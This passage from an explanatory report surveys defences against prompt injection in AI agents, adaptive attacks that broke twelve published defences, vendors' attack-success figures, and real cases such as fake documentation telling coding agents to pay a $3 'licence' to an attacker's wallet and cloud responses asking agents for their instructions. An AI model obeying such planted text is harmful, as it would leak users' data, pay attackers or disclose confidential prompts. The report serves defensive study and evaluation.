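If the search finds a bad path, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can then revise the plan, perhaps by adding a request for approval. CaMeLoT does not calculate how many times a loop will run, so it checks every possible number and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

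*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system in which the model chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, instead of following a plan fixed in advance. When a tool returns text that would lower the integrity of the context, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

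FIDES gives each value an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. A value made from two others is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two. The two main rules FIDES enforces are that an agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of action, and that it may send data only to people allowed to read it.

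Sometimes the next step depends on the hidden text. An employee might ask the agent to check whether a supplier's e-mail proposes a meeting and, if so, add it to the calendar. FIDES can send the question to a quarantined model, restrict the answer to yes or no, and pass that single word to the planning model. An attacker may be able to change the answer from no to yes, but can't use it to send the planning model an instruction.

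Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the number of successful injections, after they removed cases the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, averaged over the benchmark's four environments.

| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 42% |
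| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 50% |

Adding label checks to an ordinary agent stopped every attack but halved the number of tasks it completed, because the checks applied Biba's rule directly. FIDES regained some of those tasks. Its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points with o1, a stronger model that made better use of the variables. Many of the remaining failures were by design, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the checks block. Programmers make the same kind of request when they want a coding agent to follow a README.

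The zeros are less impressive than they look because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a real deployer does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. The researchers also left the forced yes-or-no answers out of this test because few of the tasks needed them.

### Progent: permissions that can only shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks only its tool calls. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to a tool if their arguments meet certain conditions. One rule might allow the agent to send messages, but only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

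A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It may propose changes as the work proceeds, because a task can turn out to need tools that the request did not mention. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that settles such logical questions, makes the comparison. A change that would allow anything new needs approval from a person or a preset rule. An injection might fool the model that writes the policy, but it can't give the agent a new permission without that approval.

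With GPT-4o, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The guarantee gave no protection in that setting, so the low rates reflect how well the policy-writing model chose its rules. On AgentDojo, the rate was 2.5% when the initial policy stayed fixed and zero when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do.

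The three systems divide the work differently:

| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Once, from the user's request alone | Step by step, with untrusted text hidden | Step by step, by an agent that reads everything |
| What the software checks | Where each value came from and who may read it | Whether untrusted data influenced the call, and who may read the data | The tool's name and the values |
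| What the deployer provides | Policies for the tools | Labels for data sources, and policies | Permanent rules, if wanted |
| Changes to an existing agent | A rebuild | A new planner | A check in front of the tools |

All three treat the user's request as trustworthy. That suits an employee's assistant, but the shop's support agent takes requests from customers, some of whom want to defraud the shop. If a customer asked for a $900 refund, CaMeL would write a plan to pay it, and only a policy on the refund tool could stop the payment.

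Progent lets a company add permanent rules that outrank those written for each task. A call that a higher-ranked rule forbids stays forbidden even if a lower-ranked rule allows it, whereas hierarchy training only makes that outcome likely. But Progent's conditions check one call's arguments at a time, so a rule against refunds above $100 would still allow nine refunds of $100. The payment service still has to keep the running total.

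### What tests by outsiders found

Narisetty and colleagues conclude in a June 2026 review that researchers had tested all these systems only on fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences had looked strong in such tests until attackers who adapted to them broke twelve in 2025. Narisetty and colleagues' conclusion is slightly too sweeping, as they acknowledge that Shi and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on Progent. Those attacks raised the attack success rate only marginally.

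Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own adaptive test. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's policies. They wrote one attack template that presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the policy-writing model would permit it. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three runs.

| Environment | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
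|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This test settles very little. The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, so it was probably weak, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. The workspace results can't show any benefit from Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same 24 user tasks with the same settings, so they don't show how Progent would perform with other tasks, models or attacks. Nobody tried to reach the attacker's goal using only the calls that Progent allowed. The researchers also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this type.

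Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about fifteen times as many calls to a language model per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test, in which another model rewrote each injection over six rounds, learning only how often the previous versions had succeeded. Against an agent based on GPT-4o mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. An attacker might exceed 7.7%, because Ma and colleagues refined the attacks against a version of Progent that used a different model to write its policies. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences tested, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did.

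The number of lost tasks depends heavily on the kind of work. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks in which the agent cannot know every step at the outset and must replan as it works. For example, it may have to log in to a website with a code that arrives by e-mail. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. The table gives the share of the AgentDyn tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them.

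| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 0% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 0% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 0% | 3% |

CaMeL completed none of the tasks because its program can't add steps after it starts. No attack succeeded against it either, but that security has no practical value if the agent can't complete any tasks. Progent had to set permissions for 27 to 39 tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, so a business with mostly routine requests would lose far fewer tasks. The shop's refunds are routine, but booking travel on unfamiliar websites is closer to the tasks in the benchmark.

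### Rules that need judgement

Software can easily compare a refund with $100, but it is harder to write code that checks whether a customer has understood and accepted the terms of a booking. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, estimate that about two-thirds of the requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, concern how the agent conducts the conversation. For example, the agent must offer insurance, summarise the booking and get explicit confirmation before it charges the customer. A tool call doesn't record whether the agent did any of this.

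PolicyGuard assigns these checks to a second language model, so it falls between a rule in the prompt and a rule in code. Whenever the agent tries to change something, such as a reservation, this verifier reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it reports the unmet requirements to the agent, which can then go back and offer the insurance.

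Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which checks a call's arguments with automatically generated Python code. In each case, the verifier was the same model as the agent. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent handled correctly in all four attempts.

| Agent | No checks | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
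| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The gains were six, three and six tasks, too few to be sure of the effect on each model, though the pooled results support an overall improvement. PolicyGuard did best on the 24 tasks where the agent should refuse, getting all of them right in every attempt with every model. ToolGuard also blocked many legitimate changes, which explains why it made two of the agents worse. Access to the conversation was essential. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a version of the verifier that used only the written policy, all 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change failed.

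The verifier is also a model that reads the conversation, so a customer who can mislead the agent may mislead the verifier too. PolicyGuard remained as accurate at refusing under three adversarial probes, but it offers no guarantee like the payment service's. The shop could use software to enforce the limit and a verifier to check that the agent has followed the rest of the procedure.

### Limiting what one agent can combine

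A deployer can also reduce the risk by limiting what an agent can access. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out, but removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Copilot had all three in the EchoLeak attack.

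Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a broader design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes things or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an assistant manages a user's inbox, and a spam message contains an instruction to forward the user's private mail. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it without private data, or require a person to approve each message to a new recipient.

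The shop's support agent has all three properties, because it reads complaints, looks up customers' records and pays refunds. The shop can't remove the complaints or the records, so it has to restrict the agent's actions. It could allow automatic refunds of up to $100 to the card that paid for the order and send everything else to an employee. Refunds within that limit still carry some risk. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege.

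The rule applies to a session, but an agent's memory can carry untrustworthy input from one session into the next. So a deployer has to treat stored notes as untrusted unless their labels show otherwise.

Meta also cautions that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that human approval doesn't suit processes that run in the background.

### What outside checks leave open

An attack can do harm through the agent's answer alone. If a planted passage in a manual leads the support agent to give a customer dangerous advice about a coffee machine, the agent has made no improper tool call for the software to block. Costa and colleagues note that an e-mail could likewise make FIDES's quarantined model return an empty summary. CaMeL and Progent do not cover such harms either. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an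 agent to prefer one legitimate hotel to another.

In some tasks, an agent's action has to depend on outside text. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the amount and account number have to come from the bill, so a forged bill can redirect the payment without any extra tool call. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm the account, but this brings back the problem of users approving carelessly. Narisetty and colleagues consider such tasks the deepest open problem for these defences.

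The policies and labels can be wrong. On ASB, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the policy-writing model permitted them. Labels are wrong when a user pastes in a stranger's text, because it is then treated as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

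An attacker can also tamper with a policy. An intruder with access to the payment service's settings could raise the limit from $100 to $1,000 as easily as in a system prompt, so the shop needs the same reviews, version histories and signatures for both. The payment service is still much less exposed, because a customer's message can influence the order number and amount it receives, but no wording in the message can change the limit.

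An attacker can get around a sound rule through flaws elsewhere in the application. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that this happened with ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting meant to stop data from leaving a conversation. A reference monitor protects only the routes that pass through it, so the shop should check refunds in the payment service rather than in the agent's own program. The limit then also applies to any other program that can request a refund.

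## What attack success rates and incident counts show

Researchers usually use the attack success rate to summarize how well a model or an outside check resists attacks. It is the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate depends so much on the test that published figures for one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, range from 0% to 100%.

### What a test counts

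An agent's attack success rate depends on what the test counts as success. Suppose a supplier's manual contains a hidden instruction to e-mail the online shop's customer list to an outsider. One test might count the attack as successful if the agent's answer repeats part of the instruction, another if the agent calls the e-mail tool, and a third only if the list leaves the company. The same agent would have the highest attack success rate on the first test and the lowest on the third. Google uses a strict criterion in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*. The agent has to summarise an e-mail containing a malicious prompt, and the attack succeeds only if the agent follows the prompt and discloses sensitive information.

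Many tests use another language model to score the results, but cleverly worded text can mislead that model too. For *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Some attackers can read a model's weights, some can see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and some see only the text it writes. Attackers also differ in whether they know about the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an instruction in the tool results. On Llama 3.3 70B, automated attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time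 when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total* (2026) lists results for five models on LivePI, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7%) and most often against Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%). But in the benchmark's 15 group-chat cases, every attack succeeded against all five models, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026). This is a small sample, and if the true success rate against a model were 82%, attacks would still succeed in all 15 cases about 5% of the time. Even so, if half the benchmark had consisted of group chats like these, every model's total would have been at least 50%.

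### A hundred tries at 1%

If each try succeeds independently with probability 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real tries are not independent, partly because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Let pᵢ be the chance that one try succeeds in scenario i. Over N scenarios, the expected share in which at least one of n tries succeeds is

(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

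Two agents that both fail 1% of single tries can differ in how often they fail under repeated tries. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing on each try in every scenario, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed in about 63% of scenarios. If an agent always fails in one scenario out of a hundred and never fails in the rest, an attacker who tries 100 times will succeed in the same 1% of scenarios as one who tries once.

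Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without added safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one try and 78.6% of the time with 200, according to figures that the website Superalign reproduces. If each try had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight tries would be enough to reach about 79%, and 200 would almost certainly include a success. Some scenarios therefore evidently resisted nearly every attack. In a restricted coding environment, attacks failed even with 200 tries.

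One successful try can also make later ones more likely to succeed. Once a text works against one company's assistant, the attacker can send it to a thousand other companies that use the same product, with much better odds than on the first attempt. The deployer can lower the odds, for instance by blocking an account after several suspicious messages. The formula for independent tries is therefore useful for showing why a small success rate can still be a risk, but it is a poor way to predict how often attacks will succeed.

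### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a list of attacks written in advance, whereas an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defence being tested. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an opponent knows how a system works, and Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language models should assume the same. They point to earlier research on image-recognition systems, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

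The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, reached a similar conclusion from its own experiments on agents. NIST lists the need for adaptive evaluations among the main insights. A system that handles every known attack may still have weaknesses that only new attacks reveal.

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, put this into practice in October 2025. They chose twelve published defences and tried to break each one with whichever of their methods seemed most promising. The three automated methods share a loop, which proposes candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and uses the result to propose better ones:

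- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate which changes of wording would help. Nasr and colleagues found these unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it when they work.
- Search methods keep a pool of texts and have a language model suggest variations on the most successful.

The fourth method was an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks. The table shows the results of the automated attacks.

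| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on harmful examples | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on separate sections for instructions and data | 100% |
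| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify texts as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies texts as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, and the others target prompt injection. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign offers the clearest comparison, because both of its figures come from agent tasks in AgentDojo. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the adaptive search 96%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching also held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%.

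The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's procedure and the attacks therefore had different goals. The attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, whereas the attack on Meta SecAlign had to make an agent take a harmful action.

Many of the successful texts contained nothing that looked like an attack. They presented the harmful step as company policy or as a routine condition for completing the user's request. A classifier could catch more of these texts only by also blocking many legitimate ones.

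People did better than the automated methods. On a selection of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in all of them, although the participants had only limited information about the systems. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. The human result means that at least one person in a large group succeeded in each scenario, so a lone attacker would probably do worse.

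### Attackers' budgets and combined defences

One objection to these results is that Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker more than a real one would have. They assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation it would take. They also gave the search each classifier's confidence scores. A customer of the shop would not have those scores and could not send the shop's agent unlimited messages. GCG, a well-known gradient attack, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a suffix of about 20 tokens, and the shop could block the account long before the end.

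The objection is strongest for a closed system that limits each user's attempts. It is weaker when a company relies on an open-weight model or a public classifier, because the attacker can test every attempt on a private copy and send the company only the finished text. The objection also doesn't account for the results from human attackers. Nasr and colleagues accept that security can depend on how much computation an attack requires, as it does in cryptography, but they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

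A second objection is that most of these tests evaluated one defence at a time, whereas deployers combine them. If three filters each missed 10% of attacks, and their misses were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three. But an attacker can make the misses coincide by optimising one text against all three filters together. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked against several filters combined. They still consider filters worth having against careless or opportunistic attackers.

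Layered defenses seem to help somewhat. In Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate over 200 tries at the computer-use tasks from 78.6% to 57.1%, or by about a quarter. That reduction would be useful in a low-risk application but inadequate for an agent that can empty a bank account.

All twelve defences try to stop attackers from misleading the model or to detect their attempts. None limits what an agent can do once misled, so the results are not evidence against external enforcement, such as a refund limit in the payment service. The later adaptive tests of CaMeL and Progent support that distinction, though no one has yet attacked those systems as hard as the twelve defences.

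Nasr and colleagues also acknowledged that one kind of training might help. In work on images, models became meaningfully more robust when their developers optimised new attacks against them throughout training, instead of preparing a fixed set beforehand. The models were protected only against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI has since trained its models in much the same way.

### System cards from 2026

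According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play. In August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, compared with 3.77% for its indirect attacks.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large improvement a month later. The next table shows its indirect injection results beside the older ones for Claude Opus 4.6.

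| Model | Test | What the rate measures | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's collection | Any success in 15 tries | Not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collection | Any success in 15 tries | On | 8.5% |
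| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, computer use | One try | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, computer use | Any success in 200 tries | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, computer use | Any success in 200 tries | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, coding | Any success in 200 tries | On or off | 0% |

GPT-Red's attack success rate against OpenAI's newer model was one-eighteenth of its rate against the older one. For attacks from Gray Swan, a company that specialises in testing AI systems, the newer model's rate was about a third of the older one's. Part of this difference comes from the units, because the Gray Swan rates cover 15 tries. If the tries were independent, 27.0% and 8.5% would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per try, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The newer model therefore improved much more against the attacker that OpenAI trains with than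 against attacks from elsewhere. This fits the pattern that Nasr and colleagues describe in image models, which are most robust against the kinds of attack used in training.

Gray Swan's attacks could also have been harder. They were 1,810 texts selected from competitions held between January and April 2026, months before Astra's release in September. Competitors in such events adapt their attacks to the models they face, but a benchmark built from those texts is a fixed test for every later model. An attacker who could revise the texts against Astra would probably achieve a success rate above 8.5%.

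Developers and governments both now use these competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a large public competition on indirect prompt injection against agents. The team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and researchers from CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

Anthropic's models have improved too. In a June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. Digital Applied (2026) cites the same card for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, which succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

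A figure like 0.41% can mean two different things, even when the number of attempts is known. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, the model is very hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that worked, and the attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed at least once in about 56% of scenarios.

Readers therefore can't rank developers by these numbers, because the attackers, tasks, units and safeguards all differ, and each developer decides which of its results to publish. Astra would look about 270 times as secure as Opus 4.6 if its 0.21% were compared with the 57.1% for Opus 4.6, but less secure if its 8.5% were compared with the 0% for Opus 4.6. Comparisons between one developer's models on the same test, such as the two GPT-Red results, are much more reliable.

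Results for one model are also a poor guide to others in the same family. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. Its failure rate of 2.87% is nearly fourteen times the 0.21% reported for Astra, although both models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks.

A fair comparison would give every model the same tasks and every attacker the same budget and information. Salbego (2026) proposes a method along these lines in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, based on a study of 14 models. The method uses adaptive attacks and isolates one variable at a time. Adaptive attacks make a fair comparison harder because the attack text differs from model to model, so attackers must put the same effort into finding it for each one.

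Testers' incentives also matter, because a high attack success rate helps a company that sells protection and a low one helps a company that sells models. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, has the highest attack success rates on models from every provider and is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That claim may be correct, but it shows only that the attack can be made to work. A buyer also needs to know how often it works and how much effort it takes.

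### Planted text, obedience and harm

TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure how often attack attempts succeeded in its test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. That probability also depends on how often an agent encounters hostile text and what the agent can do.

At the ten hostile texts a day assumed earlier, the shop's agent would read 3,650 a year. If each had a 0.21% chance of working, about eight would work. At 2.87%, about 105 would. Most everyday attacks are probably weaker than GPT-Red's, so the real numbers might be far lower, but a single competent attacker who tries repeatedly could make them higher. A text that does work causes no financial loss if the payment service rejects the refund.

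Most real-world evidence comes from security companies, and it is strongest for the first stage, text that somebody has planted. Forcepoint found ten sets of malicious instructions aimed at AI agents, whose goals included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani said the impact depended on the agent's privileges, and that the risk was low for a browser assistant that can only summarise pages. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, as Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

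Zscaler, another security company, went further and tested whether models would obey the text it found. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler documented. In both, the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their sites, and hid the instructions from human visitors.

One site posed as the documentation for a programming library. Its hidden text claimed that a coding agent needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed the payment to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler ran its own agent against the site with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it legitimate, but no model did when Zscaler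 also supplied the real site for comparison.

The attack succeeded against four of 26 models, but that 15% doesn't estimate the success rate against the agents people use, because the test counted every model equally, however widely used, and ran them in Zscaler's own agent. A deployed agent might need its user's approval to pay, or have no means of payment. Mascellino reports the planted sites and the sandbox payments, but no payment by a real user's agent.

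An AI News article about a Google warning on malicious web pages suggests having a quarantined model, like CaMeL's, read each page and pass a plain-text summary to the main agent. The summary might still contain the false claim about a licence fee.

Counts of planted text can overstate or understate the number of successful attacks. Anyone can scan public web pages for hidden instructions, but the results will include copies, experiments and texts that no agent has read. Evidence that an agent followed such instructions is in private logs, and a victim whose agent recommended the wrong supplier may never suspect an attack. A rising count may reflect more attacks, or only more companies looking for them.

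Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach through prompt injection, but this figure doesn't measure how often such breaches occur.

Planted instructions can also come from a company's official software. In December 2026 a developer in China found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning prompts addressed to AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). After about an hour of normal use, some of the developer's calls to the cloud services returned a long block of English text instead of the usual answer. The text contained requests for the computer's login name and public IP address, the project's code repository address, the name of the model, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools.

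The developer checked whether somebody had tampered with the connection. The responses came with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, and a different program also received them when it sent the official tool's exact identifying string. The developer ran these checks on one machine, and another forum user could not reproduce the responses. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It called them a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The company blamed a high rate of requests, but that does not fully explain why a single request could trigger the text.

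The table separates what investigators established about EchoLeak and two of the cases above.

| Case | Did somebody plant the text? | Did a model follow it? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Only researchers, as far as Microsoft knew | Yes, in Copilot | None |
| Fake library documentation | Yes, on a live website | Yes, 4 of 26 models in Zscaler's tests | None reported outside the tests |
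| Alibaba Cloud's prompts | Yes, in live responses | No evidence that any did | None |

Alibaba Cloud's text is hard to classify by its source. A certificate can prove that a tool result came from the right company, and the shop's software might reasonably trust order data from that company's servers, but that would not entitle the company to ask the shop's agent for its instructions. An agent that complied would have revealed much of its system prompt, which many deployers treat as confidential.

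## What inspecting a system prompt can prove

An auditor who reads the online shop's system prompt finds a rule that the agent may not refund more than $100 without approval. The rule is good evidence of what the shop wants but weaker evidence of what the agent does, because an edited file, a missing search result or a customer's false story can lead the agent to issue a larger refund without approval. Regulators have started to ask for system prompts anyway, partly because a lawyer can read a prompt but not a model's weights.

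### What researchers claim for system prompts

Neumann and colleagues reviewed the research on what prompts can do. Their search for work from 2022 to 2025 returned 923 records. They screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287 that made a distinct claim about the purpose or effect of system-level instructions.

The claims fall under eight goals. Six concern the system: aligning it with somebody's values, making it easy for people to control, adapting it to a task, improving its performance, keeping its behaviour stable and keeping it secure. The other two concern the prompt as a document: how to write and maintain it, and whether outsiders can audit it. For each goal, some papers reported success and others reported problems.

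Stability matters most to an auditor. In some studies, explicit priorities among instructions kept models consistent across subjects and long conversations. In others, models followed lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher-ranked ones, or behaved differently when the same instructions came in a different order. Findings on security also conflict. A defensive prompt blocked many attacks in some studies, while in others a malicious system prompt alone was enough to jailbreak the model.

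The review recorded whether each claim was favourable, but it did not rate the strength of the evidence or trace how claims changed over time. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing older models with newer ones. But McCauley and colleagues' benchmark showed that newer models also differ widely, and an auditor who has only the prompt cannot tell how reliably a given model will follow it.

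Neumann and colleagues warn that policies based on reading prompts can create a "false sense of control". Such policies assume that a reader can tell from the text what the writer intended and how the model will behave. The second assumption can fail, as when Grok posted antisemitic replies that xAI blamed in part on an instruction to match a post's tone. Vendors can also write prompts to satisfy inspectors. A sentence about neutrality may do this while having little effect on the model's answers, which Neumann and colleagues call a compliance illusion.

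### Policies that refer to system prompts

In the United States, the main policies concern what the federal government buys. In July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only language models whose developers followed two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can show that it is open about such judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents.

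If a system prompt contains a partisan instruction, showing the prompt to the buyer reveals that judgment, whether or not the model obeys. Disclosure makes sense for this narrow purpose. But the absence of such an instruction does not show that the model is neutral, because a developer can also introduce bias through training.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must always ask a vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. If an agency needs more information, it may request items from a second list, which includes system prompts and the results of the vendor's bias tests. An agency can therefore buy a model without asking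 for either.

Neumann and colleagues note that the memorandum does not mention system prompts under model evaluations, and infer that OMB considers reading the prompts sufficient. The layout of a list is weak evidence for this, since an agency can request both the prompt and the test results. Their underlying criticism is still sound, because OMB does not ask anyone to test whether a disclosed prompt produces the behaviour it describes.

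Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise. OMB acknowledges that many agencies buy through resellers, who can supply only the information the original developer is willing to share.

American policy moved closer to testing behaviour in October 2026. A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the federal government, took effect on 19 October. The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and suspend its use at any time, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to be accurate and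 objective.

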